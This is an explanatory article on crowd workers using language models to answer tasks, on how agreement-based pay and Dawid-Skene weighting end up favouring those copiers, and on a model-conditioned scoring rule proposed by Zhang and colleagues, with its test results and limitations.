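A language model gives contributors a shared clue, with little effort, on almost any task they can paste into it. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that a third or more of the Mechanical Turk workers on a text-summarising task had used one. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites this estimate as 30 to 40 per cent. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, said that they used language models to answer open-ended questions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first was estimated from workers' behaviour and the second was self-reported.

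Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed signs of language models in their data. Of these 100, 60 per cent of those with more than five years' experience had noticed such signs, so some of the others may have missed them. The figures don't show how many contributors used language models, and researchers who worry about the problem may have been more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

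Of the 44 researchers who noticed model use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions. The most common precautions were warnings and attention checks, and about a third of the 31 disabled copying and pasting. Researchers usually became suspicious because of the writing style or an unusually fast finish. Both signs can be wrong, yet 17 of the 44 rejected submissions. A yes/no task has no writing style to examine, and a contributor can wait before clicking.

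A model's labels can also pass for a person's. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a language model and tested whether the group's agreement changed. On film ratings, agreement changed so little that the model was statistically equivalent to a human. They couldn't show the same for truthfulness ratings of a set of political statements.

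### Why users of one model earn high weights

People who ask the same model the same question tend to get the same answer, so when the model is wrong, they tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose nine people answer yes/no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". Five people work carefully and are each right 80 per cent of the time. The other four copy the answers of one model that is right 70 per cent of the time. The careful people's errors are independent of each other and of the model's. A majority vote among the five careful people is right on 94 per cent of the questions. With all nine voting, the majority is right on only 80 per cent, because the model's answer wins whenever at least one careful person agrees with it.

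| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Weight after the first vote | Average score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful contributor | 80% | 72% | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Model user | 70% | 90% | 2.21 | 0.26 |

The one-coin Dawid-Skene algorithm starts from this vote and gives each model user more than twice the weight of a careful contributor. In the next round, the four model users have a combined weight of 8.9, against 4.7 for the other five contributors. The algorithm therefore adopts the model's answer to every question, its accuracy falls to 70 per cent, and from then on it rates the model users as perfect.

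Agreement pay has a similar flaw. When the platform pairs two model users, they always agree on the same question and agree half the time on different ones, so they score 0.5. Two careful people score 0.18. On average, model users earn about 75 per cent more than careful people, although they do no work and their answers are worse. Both the payments and the weights favour them because both are calculated as if agreement were a sign of accuracy.

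### A score that discounts the model's answer

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reward only the agreement that a language model's answers don't explain. The requester asks the model the same questions, groups the tasks by its answers, and scores contributors with the Correlated Agreement rule within each group.

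Let $Z$ be the requester's model answer. For each value $k$ of $Z$, and each pair of answers $x$ and $y$ from two contributors, define

$$\Delta_k(x,y) = \Pr(x,y \mid Z=k) - \Pr(x \mid Z=k)\,\Pr(y \mid Z=k)$$

This is how much more often the pair occurs on the same task than on two different tasks with the same model answer. If contributors are honest, the expected score is the sum of the positive entries, averaged over the groups:

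$$\sum_k \Pr(Z=k) \sum_{x,y\,:\,\Delta_k(x,y)>0} \Delta_k(x,y)$$

In the example with nine people, suppose the requester uses the same model and gets the same answers. Among the questions where the model's answer is "yes", the four model users all answer "yes", so they agree as often on different questions as on the same one and score zero. Two careful people still agree more often on the same question, because they can tell when the model is wrong. The model is right on 70 per cent of the questions in each group that share a model answer, so the pair's expected score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.15. A careful contributor averages 0.076 once we include pairings with model users, which earn nothing.

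The example is simpler than reality, because a model can give different answers when asked twice. The payments can guarantee against every kind of cheating only if the requester's answers explain nearly all of the connection between the cheaters' answers, and between those answers and the truth. Zhang and colleagues show that cheating can otherwise be profitable. For instance, contributors could do the work and then answer "yes" if either their own judgment or the model's answer is "yes".

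They consider such strategies unrealistic, since anyone using them has already made the effort. Their second guarantee covers people who work honestly on some tasks and guess or copy a model's answers on the rest. It requires only that, after accounting for the requester's model answers, the answers of two careful people still have more in common than those of two model users, or of a model user and a careful person.

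Zhang and colleagues checked both conditions on existing human labels. One data set had 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot answers. They had each of five language models label the data three times, and used the three sets of labels as the answers of two cheaters and the requester. The strong condition failed, because two sets of labels from one model remained related after accounting for the third. The weaker condition held when the requester and the cheaters used the same model, but not reliably when they used different ones.

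To test whether the score could detect cheating, they replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4's labels, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90 per cent of the time. Each kind made up between 0 and 20 per cent of the crowd. The table shows how often each method ranked a randomly chosen original worker above a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Each figure in brackets is the level that the method exceeded in nine out of ten trials.

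| Labels | Output agreement | Dawid-Skene | Correlated Agreement | Score that accounts for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Better chatbot answer | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

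On the social media comments, the new score was only slightly better than ordinary Correlated Agreement on average, though it had fewer bad trials. On the chatbot comparisons, the gain was large, and in bad trials the older methods tended to rank cheaters above genuine workers. In nearly all cases, the requester needed model answers to only half the questions to beat Correlated Agreement, and sometimes to only a fifth.

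The method has several weaknesses:

- When there are few model users, or they all use different models, their answers stand out from the majority and Dawid-Skene can do as well or better.
- The requester has to guess which model the cheaters use. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each contributor against several models and keeping the lowest score.
- Some original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult tasks or had themselves cheated. A platform that withheld pay based on the score alone would punish some honest people.
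- If models are much more accurate than people, the agreement that remains between people may come from mistakes they share, and the score would reward those mistakes.

The last problem has become more pressing because contributors in late 2026 can use far stronger models than the five in the study, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Better models also make careful work more expensive to reward. On the 4-cent task, if every contributor is careful and right 90 per cent of the time, the platform has to pay about 15 cents a point when the model is right 70 per cent of the time, 66 cents when it is right 95 per cent of the time, and $3.16 when it is right 99 per cent of the time. With a model that accurate, the requester might prefer to use its answers, unless the purpose is to find out what people think.

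No one in the study was paid according to the score, so it isn't known whether paying this way would make contributors stop copying. The score also still depends on what the other contributors submit. If everyone else submits the model's answers, a careful person has nobody to agree with on the questions the model gets wrong, and earns nothing for the extra effort.
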